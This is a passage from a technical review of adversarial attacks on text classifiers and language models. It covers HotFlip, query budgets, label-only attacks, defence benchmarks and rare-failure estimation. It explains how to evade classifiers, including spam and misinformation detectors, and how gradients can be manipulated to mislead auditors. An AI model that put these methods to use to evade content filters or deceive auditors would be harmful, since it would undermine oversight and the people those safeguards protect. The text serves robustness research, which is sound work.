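The search takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. A beam search that measured the exact loss of every candidate would need about b × r × L × |V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With b = 10, r = 20, L = 200 and |V| = 70, HotFlip needs about 200 passes of each kind, while the exact search needs about 2.8 million forward passes, which would take about 47 minutes per text at a thousand passes per second.

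HotFlip approximates a beam search using less computation. Even the exact search is a heuristic and would cover only a tiny fraction of the perturbation set, since there are about 10^64 ways to flip exactly 20 of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70.

Ebrahimi and colleagues use "budget" to mean a limit on the adversary's edits, at most 10% of the characters in a document. They set no limit on queries, so the number of passes grows with the length of the text. An 800-character document allows 80 changes, which can take up to 800 forward and 800 backward passes with a beam of ten. A success rate for HotFlip therefore can't be placed in the accuracy-by-query table unless someone records the number of passes for each text.

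One way to convert gradients into an equivalent number of queries is to compare the computation they require. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, use the standard approximation that a forward pass takes 2ND arithmetic operations and a backward pass 4ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. HotFlip's 200 passes of each kind therefore require as much computation as 600 queries. But one backward pass also estimates the effect of 14,000 flips, which a query-only attacker would have to test one at a time. By that measure, the same search is equivalent to 2.8 million queries, though queries would return exact losses rather than estimates.

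No single conversion rate applies between gradient queries and black-box queries. *WADBERT* (2026) tested a detector of malicious web requests against four black-box attacks and one that ranks words by gradient. The gradient attack had the highest success rate on both datasets, using an average of 6.93 queries on one and 56.72 on the other. The paper warns that these counts are not directly comparable with black-box query budgets.

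A query limit also does little to constrain an attacker who has the model's parameters and can run a private copy. In a white-box test, the evaluator's computing time limits the attack instead.

### The news experiments

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG News, a dataset of news items in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology). Their classifier applied convolutions to the characters of each word and passed the results to an LSTM. The attack used beam search with a width of ten and could change a word only if the result was not in the vocabulary, which ruled out changes such as "mood" to "moon".

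On a tenth of the test set, the beam search attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of the texts with at least 90% confidence. Greedy search did worse, especially when the test required a confident error. For errors at 50% confidence, beam search changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character text. Around 80% of its changes were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

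HotFlip clearly outperformed the black-box attack in the comparison, which made random character changes and then queried the classifier. This result gives only limited support for white-box testing, because the two attacks differ in their search method as well as their access to the model, and the paper gives no query count for the random attack. A query-only attack that chose its changes more carefully might have performed much closer to HotFlip.

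Ebrahimi and colleagues trained three further classifiers, one with random character changes added to the training data, one with noise on the character vectors, and one with HotFlip's own flips. They then attacked all four classifiers with HotFlip on the full test set of 7,600 items, using only flips. The last column below shows accuracy under attack, calculated from the attack success rates assuming that those rates refer to correctly classified texts.

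| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.73% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| With random character changes | 91.40% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| With noise on character vectors | 91.97% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| With HotFlip flips | 92.35% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

Counting initial errors as successes changes the first and last figures to 1.8% and 30.7%, so the choice of denominator hardly matters here. Training on random changes left the classifier almost as exposed to HotFlip as standard training did. A developer who both trained and tested only with random typos could easily have missed this. Training on HotFlip's flips helped far more and slightly raised clean accuracy, whereas certified training lowered it.

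Low accuracy under attack would mean little if the altered texts no longer fit their labels. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 news items that the classifier had labelled correctly, altered half of them so that it mislabelled them, and asked crowd workers to label all 600. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the character changes made the task only slightly harder for people.

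### Word swaps and a smaller search space

The same derivation works for a classifier that reads whole words, with one-hot vectors over the vocabulary instead of the alphabet. But a swap such as "good" to "bad" changes the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words of the same part of speech whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded very common function words and swaps between forms of the same word. Against a convolutional classifier of film-review sentences, the attack then found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the correctly classified texts. Some were odd, such as a negative review on which the classifier changed its answer when "good" became "terrific".

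The drop in attack success from 98% to 2% comes partly from the model and partly from the set of allowed changes. A character-level network computes a vector for any string of letters, and one typo can move that vector a long way. When "local" was changed to "loral", for example, the closest words in the network's internal representation included "moral" and "coral". A word-level model maps all unknown strings to the same "unknown" vector. But the word-level attack had far fewer changes to choose from, so the two success rates aren't enough to tell which kind of model is more robust.

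Strict word lists also reduce the benefit of a gradient, because they leave the attacker fewer possible changes at each position. A 20-word text with eight substitutes per word has only 160 single-word changes, and a program can measure the loss for each one exactly. A gradient then replaces 160 queries, compared with 14,000 in the character example.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

HotFlip's approximation is accurate only for small steps, but replacing one character with another is a large step. Suppose the loss along the straight line from the old character to the new one is 2t − 3t², with t running from 0 to 1. The slope at t = 0 is 2, so HotFlip estimates that the flip will raise the loss by 2, but the flip actually lowers it by 1.

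How often this matters depends on how the attack uses the estimate. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou flipped one character in every word of German sentences and compared the estimated rise in a translation model's loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, which they considered good enough for ranking changes. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, checked the estimate for token swaps in a text-retrieval model. The gradient ranked the truly best token first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore very useful for narrowing tens of thousands of tokens to a shortlist, but unreliable for making the final choice.

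In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of the final choice by attacking their own character-level classifier of toxic comments and counting the flips needed to change its prediction.

| Search | Average flips needed |
|---|---|
| Random position and character | 56.0 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 |
| Gradient shortlist with exact checks, beam of 3 | 3.2 |

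Widening the beam from five to ten barely reduced the number of edits, while checking the shortlisted flips on the model removed more than a quarter of those that remained. With these checks, each attack took nearly three times as long as with the beam of ten. When few edits are allowed, the difference directly affects the measured accuracy. For example, if three well-chosen flips can make the model misclassify a text but plain HotFlip needs five, an evaluation that uses plain HotFlip and allows four flips will count that text as robust.

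A fix that needs less computation is to rank the beam by the true loss so far, which the forward passes already compute, plus the estimate for the next change. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou report that this worked better than HotFlip's original sum of estimates.

Gradients hardly helped in one of their experiments, where the attack changed every word at once just to make translations worse. Random deletions and swaps of neighbouring letters did about as much damage as gradient-guided ones. Gradients still had a clear advantage for flips, where there are many characters to choose from, and for attacks that aimed to remove or insert a particular word. Almost any typo broke the translation system, and blind search is good enough for a model that brittle. The case for white-box testing is therefore strongest for models that already withstand simple attacks.

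Misleading gradients are a more serious problem, because they make a model look robust. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a BERT classifier with a small second network trained to produce large gradients on irrelevant words and nearly uniform predictions. On sentiment analysis, the merged model gave the same predictions as the original 99% of the time, but HotFlip now tended to change words such as "of" and "the" instead of the words the prediction depended on. They were concerned about developers who want to mislead an auditor, but misleading gradients can distort any gradient-based test. The merge would have had little effect on a query-only attack, because it barely changed the model's outputs, so such an attack is a useful check on a white-box result.

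The 28.3% after adversarial training has a further weakness. To save time, the training attack took the best-scoring flips from a single backward pass and applied them all at once, up to 20% of the characters, so it could not account for flips that cancel each other out. The test attack recomputed the gradient after every change, and Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to this mismatch. They also left insertions and deletions out of both training and testing because these were much slower to generate. Including them in the test could not raise robust accuracy, so 28.3% is an upper bound for all three kinds of edit, and possibly a loose one.

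### From characters to tokens

The original HotFlip does not work on BERT or today's large language models, which take subword tokens from a fixed list as input. These models have no one-hot vector for a character and therefore no gradient for one. For example, a tokenizer might keep "good" as one token but split "goud" into two, so a single typo changes both the tokens and their number. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes HotFlip's use of gradients as valid only for character-level models.

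The formula also works when the unit is a token, and researchers have used it in several ways. Universal triggers, which *destroR* (2025) lists alongside HotFlip, are token sequences that cause errors on many inputs. *OutFlip* (2021) used word-level flips, with limits on similarity and part of speech, to generate requests that a user-intent classifier should recognise as outside its range.

Another line of work optimises all positions together instead of making a single swap. Liang and colleagues trace it from HotFlip to GBDA (2021) and then TextGrad (2023). GBDA replaces each token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary, adjusts the distributions by gradient and then samples texts from them. This makes the problem continuous, but the gradients become very small when a distribution puts nearly all its weight on one token. At a weight of 99.9%, the derivative of that weight with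 respect to the token's score is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that near such points the linear approximation fails for changes far smaller than any genuine paraphrase.

Gradient-based attacks do not always beat a good query-only search. On a BERT classifier of AG News, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured success rates of 42.09% for GBDA, 85.85% for TextGrad and 86.72% for CWBA, which uses gradients under a limit on edit distance. Their attack, Charmer, reached 98.51% without gradients. It tests every position in the text with a trial character, picks the 20 most sensitive positions and tries every character at each. The attacks had different perturbation sets, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of access to gradients. But Charmer also made the smallest changes, with an average edit distance of 3.7 characters,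 compared with 55 for TextGrad.

Charmer needs many queries because it works without gradients. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, each edit takes 401 queries to rank the positions and 1,420 to try the characters, or about 1,800 in total. An attack with 3.7 edits therefore takes roughly 6,700 queries. Enough queries can evidently make up for the missing gradient, so an evaluator who has full access to a model and wants the tightest bound has reason to run both gradient-based and query-based attacks on it.

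Recent white-box evaluations mostly combine the two sources of information, as Gil and colleagues did. In a 2025 conference paper, Howe and colleagues tested classifiers built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The attacker could add ten tokens to the end of a text. In each round, the attack used a gradient to shortlist single-token replacements, evaluated 128 of them exactly with the classifier, and kept the best one for the next round. On three tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, the attack ran for ten rounds, for a total of 1,280 exact evaluations. A baseline that tried random tokens was given the same number.

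With this design, how to count a gradient matters much less. A round takes about as much computation as 131 forward passes, and the gradient accounts for three of them, whereas backward passes make up two thirds of the computation in the original HotFlip.

On film reviews, the ten-round attack succeeded on almost 100% of the correctly classified texts for the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% for the largest. On spam, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. Training against random tokens again gave limited protection, reducing the gradient attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75% for small models and by less for larger ones.

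The success rate kept rising as Howe and colleagues gave the attack more computation. They fitted trend lines of the form

ρ / (1 − ρ) = C × κᵃ,

where ρ is the success rate, κ the computation spent, and C and a are constants for each model and task. With a = 0.5, for example, four times the computation doubles the odds of success, which would raise a 20% success rate to 33%. Such a curve is useful for predicting what a somewhat longer attack would achieve. It cannot locate robust accuracy, because the formula tends to 100% success for any model, including one that classifies some texts correctly under every allowed change.

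Some 2026 evaluations use far more computation. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts instead of labelling them, such as search rankers and the reward models used to train chatbots. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant or inferior text scores higher than a better one. Their HotFlip-guided search keeps 16 candidate texts, tries 16 token swaps on each and runs for up to 512 steps, for up to 131,072 evaluations per text. They report that smaller budgets can make models look more robust than they are, even though the attacker still has the gradients.

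## The view that queries should be limited to what an attacker can afford

An attacker with a private copy of a model can run a search as long as Tamber and colleagues'. Spammers and propagandists usually have no copy, so they submit texts to a classifier on somebody else's server and see which ones get through. On this view, a test should allow about as many queries as such a person could make, because the classifier will rarely face an attack that uses more.

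Commercial services charge for queries, and Guo and colleagues add that sending many similar texts can expose the attacker. Ye, Miao and colleagues (2022) argue in *TextHoaxer* that operators restrict queries to stop attacks, so unlimited querying is an idealised assumption. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed 50 queries per text, based on how many posts social media platforms accept from one user. Platforms do not disclose this limit, but estimates range from 10 to 100 posts a day.

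Practical constraints are often looser than the query limits that researchers base on them. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) justify a limit of 100 queries partly by noting that the free interface of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, typically accepts 200 calls a minute. At that rate an attacker makes 100 queries in 30 seconds and 10,000 in 50 minutes. A daily posting limit is much tighter, but it applies per account, and an attacker can open several accounts or wait. Przybyła and colleagues concede that some attackers face no limit, for instance if they can run their own copy of the filter. The number of queries an attacker can make could therefore be 50 on a social network and tens of thousands on a paid interface.

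Li and colleagues have a different reason for a limit, which is that defences are hard to compare without one. They think almost no model stays accurate against querying on a massive scale. If every defence ends up with near-zero accuracy, a test cannot separate the good ones from the bad, and they consider such a test unfair to defenders. They also wanted a benchmark that finished in a reasonable time.

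Certified models are an exception, since a certificate holds for any number of queries. For other models, the true worst-case accuracy may be near zero. A query limit makes these models easier to rank, but it moves the measured accuracy further from robust accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues set no query limit because that is hardest for the defence, and they still found large differences between defences. On AG News, an undefended BERT classifier had 18.2% adversarial accuracy under the TextFooler attack. Accuracy was 15.7% with SAFER, which averages predictions over random synonym replacements, and 73.0% with their own defence, which rewrites each text before classifying it. Li and colleagues' worry looks better founded on natural language inference, a harder task. There the undefended model had 1.1% adversarial accuracy and the best defence had 17.5%, with a clean accuracy of only 41.4%.

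These attacks had no query limit, but they did not run for long. TextFooler's search ends by itself, after an average of 334 queries per text against the undefended news classifier and 520 against the rewriting defence.

### Greedy search and its query count

TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack are all greedy searches with word importance ranking. The ranking takes one query per word, or 44 for an AG News text of average length. The attack then starts with the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the correct label and tries its substitutes one by one, which takes up to 50 queries for a list of 50. If a substitute changes the predicted label, the search ends. Otherwise the attack keeps the substitute that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

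For a text of L words with K substitutes each, a search that works on m words needs at most

L + K × m queries,

plus one for the original text. With L = 44 and K = 50, that is 94 queries for one word, 294 for five words and 2,244 for all 44. In practice the greedy count is often lower, because the attack discards substitutes that fail a similarity or grammar check before it queries the classifier.

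Greedy search is this short because it never returns to a word. If two substitutions cause an error only in combination, and neither lowers the probability alone, it will probably miss them. A genetic attack can find such pairs, but it can keep producing new generations of texts indefinitely.

### Li and colleagues' protocol

Li and colleagues proposed their benchmark in 2021 because papers on defences used different synonym lists, query limits and edit limits, which made their results impossible to compare. They fixed four limits for every attack:

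- at most 50 substitutes per word
- a similarity of at least 0.84 between the original and the altered text, measured by a sentence encoder
- changes to at most 30% of the words in AG News items and 10% in IMDB reviews
- at most 50 queries per word of the text, or about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average 208-word review.

They chose 50 substitutes by experiment. Longer lists lowered the accuracy of BERT under attack, but beyond 50 the further drop was minimal.

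A fifth rule bars the defender from seeing the attacker's synonym list, which some earlier defences had used in training. When Li and colleagues allowed defences to train on the list, accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack rose from 31.8% to 46.6% for SAFER and from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE, which trains on mixtures of synonym vectors. A real defender cannot choose which synonyms an attacker uses, so the lower figures are fairer.

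The query limit barely restricts a greedy attack. Li and colleagues set it at the length of a full greedy pass, 50 substitutes for each of L words, so the search can exceed it only by trying nearly every substitute for every word. If the attack changes every word it works on, the 30% edit limit stops it after 13 words in a 44-word text, which takes at most 694 queries. TextFooler averaged 317 queries against undefended BERT, about a seventh of the 2,200 allowed. BERT's accuracy under attack was 19.1%, close to the 18.2% that Gupta and colleagues reported without a query limit, although the two tests also differed in their edit limits and possibly in their denominators.

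The limit excludes searches that need many queries. A genetic attack with 60 texts and 40 generations, the size that Jia and colleagues used, needs at least 2,400 evaluations, which is more than the limit allows for an average news item. Li and colleagues tried a genetic attack and a similar population-based search, but left them out because they were slow and weak within the limit. Their results therefore show how defences perform against greedy search, and the same defences may perform much worse against an attacker willing to make more queries.

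The table gives accuracy in percent for undefended BERT and five of the eleven defences. Clean accuracy is for the full test sets, and accuracy under attack is for 1,000 texts.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
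| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

Data augmentation adds successful attacks to the training texts. RanMASK is a form of randomized smoothing that masks words. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that shifts the word vectors a small distance in the direction that raises the loss. Li and colleagues' variant, FreeLB++, removes the limit on that distance and takes more steps (30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB).

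The ranking depends on the attack. On AG News, FreeLB++ beat the next-best defence by 13 points under TextFooler but came seventh of eleven under BERT-Attack, where RanMASK led. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a language model instead of a fixed table of word vectors, so it tests different changes. FreeLB++ still ranks first on both datasets when each defence is scored by its lowest accuracy across these two attacks and a third, TextBugger. However, its lead shrinks to 3.2 points over data augmentation on AG News and 1.4 points over SAFER on IMDB. Leads that small could be due to which 1,000 texts were sampled.

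Li and colleagues cared about running time partly because smoothed defences run the model many times per query. On AG News, they averaged the scores of 100 altered copies of the text for each prediction, so each query required 100 runs of the underlying model. They averaged scores instead of counting votes because voting would have hidden the scores that these attacks need. Against RanMASK, TextFooler made an average of 583 queries per text, which meant more than 50 million model runs for the test sample.

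### What later comparisons kept

These results are from 2021, and later work has not settled on the same protocol. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) set out to extend the benchmark, which they considered too limited in tasks and defences. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger on the whole test sets of six datasets, using the TextAttack library's default settings, which impose no query limit.

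FreeLB helped little in Wang and Lin's tests. On single sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), BERT kept 6.6% accuracy under TextFooler without a defence and 8.6% with FreeLB. The best method, a variant of temperature scaling that divides the model's raw scores by a large number during training, kept 43.3%. It took about 1.1 times as long to train as an undefended model, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB. Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++, so the two benchmarks do not show whether it is better than temperature scaling. But the gap between 8.6% and 43.3% is further evidence that greedy attacks can distinguish between defences without a query limit.

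Some of the 43.3% may not be real robustness. Wang and Lin note that a badly calibrated model can obstruct score-based attacks because its probabilities barely change when a word changes, and they say temperature scaling corrects this. An attack that doesn't use probabilities would help test that explanation.

Other recent papers on defences have also relied on older attacks and default settings. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) used TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, a similar synonym attack from 2019, citing TextAttack's limited support for newer methods. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) compared its defence for BERT with eleven others under TextFooler's default parameters to match an earlier paper. Shared software has standardised these tests more than any agreement about how many queries an attacker can make.

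### Searching with labels alone

The realism argument also applies to what the classifier returns. Przybyła and colleagues point out that a social network that rejects a post does not reveal that it rated the post "27% credible". Their own attack still uses such scores, partly because they did not want to publish a tool that real attackers could use directly. Much of the work on small query budgets since 2022 has instead used label-only attacks.

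Word importance ranking fails without scores because deleting one word rarely changes the label. Many label-only attacks therefore start from a badly altered text that the classifier already gets wrong. From there, the label alone is enough to test whether a version closer to the original is still misclassified. Suppose a random start changes eight words of a 20-word review. The attack restores the original words one at a time, querying the classifier after each, and puts the substitute back if the label becomes correct. Eight queries might reduce the changes from eight words to three, and the attack can then look for closer synonyms for those three.

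The methods differ mainly in how they improve the first misclassified text. Earlier attacks used genetic search, which queries the classifier for every member of a population of candidate texts. Ye and colleagues keep a single text and represent it by the distance between each substitute and the original word in a word-vector space. Their attack changes these distances at random, converts the result back into permitted synonyms, and checks on the attacker's own machine whether the text has become more similar to the original. It uses this comparison to guide the next change and queries the classifier only to confirm that the new text is still misclassified.

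Starting far from the original text can waste queries, because the attack has to undo most of its own changes. Zhu and colleagues therefore start from the original and use labels to rank its words. They make as many copies of the text as it has words, mask several random words in each copy, and query the classifier for each copy's label. They then fit a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, and attack the words with the largest coefficients first. Ranking the words in a 44-word text takes 44 of the 100 queries.

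Liang and colleagues also start from the original, but object to scoring words one at a time. Their PivotAttack, from March 2026, searches for a small group of words that keeps the prediction stable while other words change. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone did not make the prediction stable enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. The attack then replaces the words in that group.

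Guo and colleagues' LBA, from July 2026, again uses a random start, but later steps can revisit any word that the start changed. It proposes one substitution at a time and decides by chance whether to query the classifier with the result. A query is more likely when the text is fluent and similar to the original, and when the substitution is at a position that has often appeared in successful attacks on the same text.

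### Results with 50 to 1,000 queries

Ye and colleagues called 1,000 queries a tight budget in 2022. Zhu and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both set a limit of 100 for their main tests. Guo and colleagues based their budgets on the average number of queries TextFooler needs on each dataset, ranging from about half that average to somewhat above it. Their budgets were 50 to 150 queries for short film reviews and 400 to 1,000 for IMDB.

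Success rates vary widely between papers, even with the same attack, dataset and query limit. The table shows the success rates of TextHoaxer, an attack by Ye and colleagues, against BERT on MR, a dataset of short film reviews, with a limit of 100 queries.

| Test by | Attack success rate | Average share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | 37.0% | 4.9% |
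| Guo and colleagues | 93.6% | 16.9% |

The edit limit is almost certainly the main cause of the difference, though the BERT models and test samples may also differ. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, or one word in a 20-word review. Guo and colleagues count any error that the random start finds. "Accuracy at 100 queries" is therefore as hard to interpret without knowing the edit limit as it is without knowing the attack.

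The same caution applies to language models. The next table shows results on the same kind of reviews for LimeAttack, PivotAttack and LBA, each tested by the researchers who proposed it. Only one of the language models, marked in the table, was fine-tuned for the task. The others relied on general training or a prompt.

| Attack | Model | Queries | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
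| LimeAttack | GPT-3 | 100 | 61% | 4.8% |
| LimeAttack | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 100 | 25% | 5.6% |
| PivotAttack | Gemma 3 | 100 | 62.2% | 4.8% |
| PivotAttack | Qwen2.5 | 100 | 44.1% | 6.4% |
| PivotAttack | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 100 | 32.1% | 6.4% |
| LBA | LLaMA 2 | 50 | 89.6% | 14.9% |
| LBA | Vicuna | 50 | 96.6% | 11.4% |
| LBA | GPT-4o | 50 | 71.7% | 19.8% |

LBA changed more than three times as large a share of the words in attacking GPT-4o as LimeAttack did in attacking the older ChatGPT, so the much higher success rate against GPT-4o does not show that it is the weaker model. The LimeAttack figures also come from only 100 reviews, which leaves a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. In one such test, fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to attack on most datasets, and the attack success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 16.1% to 3.9%.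 All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

A fixed number of queries also makes classifiers of long texts look stronger. With 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded against BERT on 47.5% of short film reviews but on 9.7% of Yelp reviews, which are about seven times as long. An attack on a long review has many more words to test with the same number of queries. Part of the gap may also reflect real robustness, since the two classifiers had different training data.

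Przybyła and colleagues allowed 50 queries per text in attacks on BERT classifiers that detect propaganda and other unreliable content. BERT-Attack changed the decision on 34.6% of propaganda texts, which averaged 24 words, and on none of the news articles, which averaged 709. On the articles, it used up all 50 queries before it finished ranking the words. When they replaced the ranking with a random order, it succeeded on 11.0% of the articles. Their own simple attack, which has a language model rephrase parts of the text and submits the rephrasings, succeeded on 30.0%.

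An evaluator who ran only the original BERT-Attack would have concluded that the news classifier was immune to attacks limited to 50 queries. A test with a low limit is therefore informative only if the attack is suited to that limit. Przybyła and colleagues' attacks had the highest combined score for success and similarity at limits of 10 to 100 queries, while a beam search designed for unlimited querying had an advantage only at 250.

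### Better altered texts or lower accuracy

Many papers on label-only attacks use the query limit to compare attacks by the quality of the texts they produce, not to measure a classifier. Ye and colleagues gave the same random start to six attacks, including TextFooler and other score-based methods, which received labels instead of scores. All six therefore left the AG News classifier with the same accuracy, 2.8%, and the comparison was of how they used the rest of their 1,000 queries. TextHoaxer ended with 15.8% of words changed and an average similarity of 0.63, while the genetic attack ended with 17.8% and 0.61.

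The 2.8% also can't be compared with the 19.1% that Li and colleagues measured for BERT on the same dataset. Their protocol required a similarity of at least 0.84. TextHoaxer's texts averaged 0.63, which suggests that the protocol would have rejected most of them. Guo and colleagues' comparison is set up the same way, and LBA ranks first because its texts are more fluent and closer to the originals.

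When a test limits how many words an attack can change, an attack that needs fewer changes lowers the measured accuracy. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on three reviews by changing 6%, 12% and 20% of the words, and a better one does so by changing 5%, 9% and 18%. Without an edit limit, both have a success rate of 100%. With a limit of 10%, the first attack succeeds on one review and the second on two, so the classifier's accuracy is 67% under the first attack and 33% under the second. Zhu and colleagues' test has an edit limit, so its success rates can be evidence about the classifier as well as the attacks.

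## The view that the share of failing perturbations matters more than the worst one

Robust accuracy counts a text as a failure if any member of its perturbation set fools the classifier. Suppose a film review has a billion permitted versions and the classifier mislabels one of them. A perfect search would find that version, so the review would count the same as one with half its versions mislabeled. But if the changes come from writers who happen to prefer one synonym to another, hardly anyone will submit the failing version.

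Some researchers measure the share of perturbations that fail. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, object that once a counterexample exists, a yes-or-no test gives no idea of how robust the network is. They also argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk. For example, a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car will almost certainly not be perfect, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that the inputs close to a given one are not equally likely, so a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. They limit this claim to settings without an adversary.

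The measure needs a sampling distribution D, which assigns a probability D(x′) to each member of S(x). The failure share of a text x with correct label y is

p(x) = Σ over x′ in S(x) of D(x′) × 1[f(x′) ≠ y].

If D is uniform, p is the fraction of S(x) that the classifier mislabels. Robust accuracy counts only the texts with p = 0, provided that D gives every member of S(x) nonzero probability.

Robust accuracy and accuracy on randomly altered texts can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose classifier A mislabels one in a million versions of every text, while classifier B labels every version of half the texts correctly but mislabels half the versions of the others. A has 0% robust accuracy and 99.9999% accuracy on randomly altered texts, while B has 50% and 75%. A is the better choice for an operator who expects only ordinary variation, but B is better if the operator expects a capable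 attacker.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a training compromise that lets the model fail on a small proportion of perturbations. It argues that training against the worst case is overly conservative and lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

### What random queries can establish

An evaluator can estimate p by drawing versions from D and querying the classifier with each. The probability that Q independent queries all miss the failing versions is (1 − p)^Q. For p = 0.001, that is 37% at 1,000 queries and 5% at 3,000. If N samples contain no failure, setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/N, or 0.1% for 3,000 samples.

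The same formula gives the accuracy against an attacker who only guesses. Classifier A would keep 99.9% accuracy after 1,000 random queries per text but only 37% after a million.

The bound gives very little assurance against a directed search. Three million samples without a failure would put p below one in a million, but at p = 10^-6, a review with 10^31 permitted versions, the median for Jia and colleagues, would still have 10^25 failing ones. A search has to find only one of them, and it can use the model's scores or gradients to do so.

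Training on random samples has the same problem. Jia and colleagues augmented their training data with 1 to 64 randomly altered copies of each review. The copies helped somewhat, but accuracy under the genetic attack was never high. Many of the remaining errors required changing many words at once, and random copies cover hardly any of those combinations.

Plain sampling also becomes too expensive when p is small. To put p below one in a billion, an evaluator needs three billion queries per text, or about 35 days at a thousand per second. Webb and colleagues reduce the cost with adaptive multi-level splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. Let s be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so that a version fails when s reaches zero. The procedure might run as follows:

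1. Draw 1,000 random versions and find the value of s that only the top tenth reach.
2. Copy those 100 versions until there are 1,000 again, and change each copy in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below that value.
3. Repeat with the new 1,000 versions until s reaches zero.

Each level is a tenth as likely as the one before, so nine levels correspond to one in a billion. With ten steps per copy, this takes about 80,000 queries. The procedure would never end if p were exactly zero, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. Their motivating examples are image recognition and aircraft collision avoidance. The method needs scores, so an evaluator who sees only labels could not use it.

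Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a similar problem in small language models. They estimated how often a random input makes the model output a particular token, when that probability is between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to get the true values, then allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls. The best methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the token and weights each one down to compensate. If the method makes an input 10,000 times as likely, and that input produces the token, it counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton chose these inputs using gradients with respect to one-hot vectors, which HotFlip also uses.

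This makes measuring the share of failures similar to attacking. Wu and Hilton note that any attack can serve as an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the correction, and an evaluator who estimates a tiny p this way also finds failing texts. They also tested methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values without finding a failure, which did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues that line of work with an estimator that uses the activations of a model's final layer.

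### The robustness radius and the failures beyond it

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, applied both ways of measuring to the same text classifiers. They call r a robustness radius of a text if no version with at most r substituted words fools the classifier, and the maximum radius R is the largest such r. Showing that R is 3 requires a version with four substituted words that fools the classifier and a proof that no version with three or fewer does.

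Finding the failing version with the fewest changes is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Counting all the failing versions is even harder. If every word of a 215-word review, the average length in their IMDB data, had five substitutes, the review would have about 204 million versions with exactly three changes and 54 billion with exactly four.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, had earlier measured the radius as a distance between word vectors. They used a tree search to find an upper bound and a proof method to find a lower bound. For some IMDB reviews, they proved that replacing any one word with any other word could not change a small CNN's classification.

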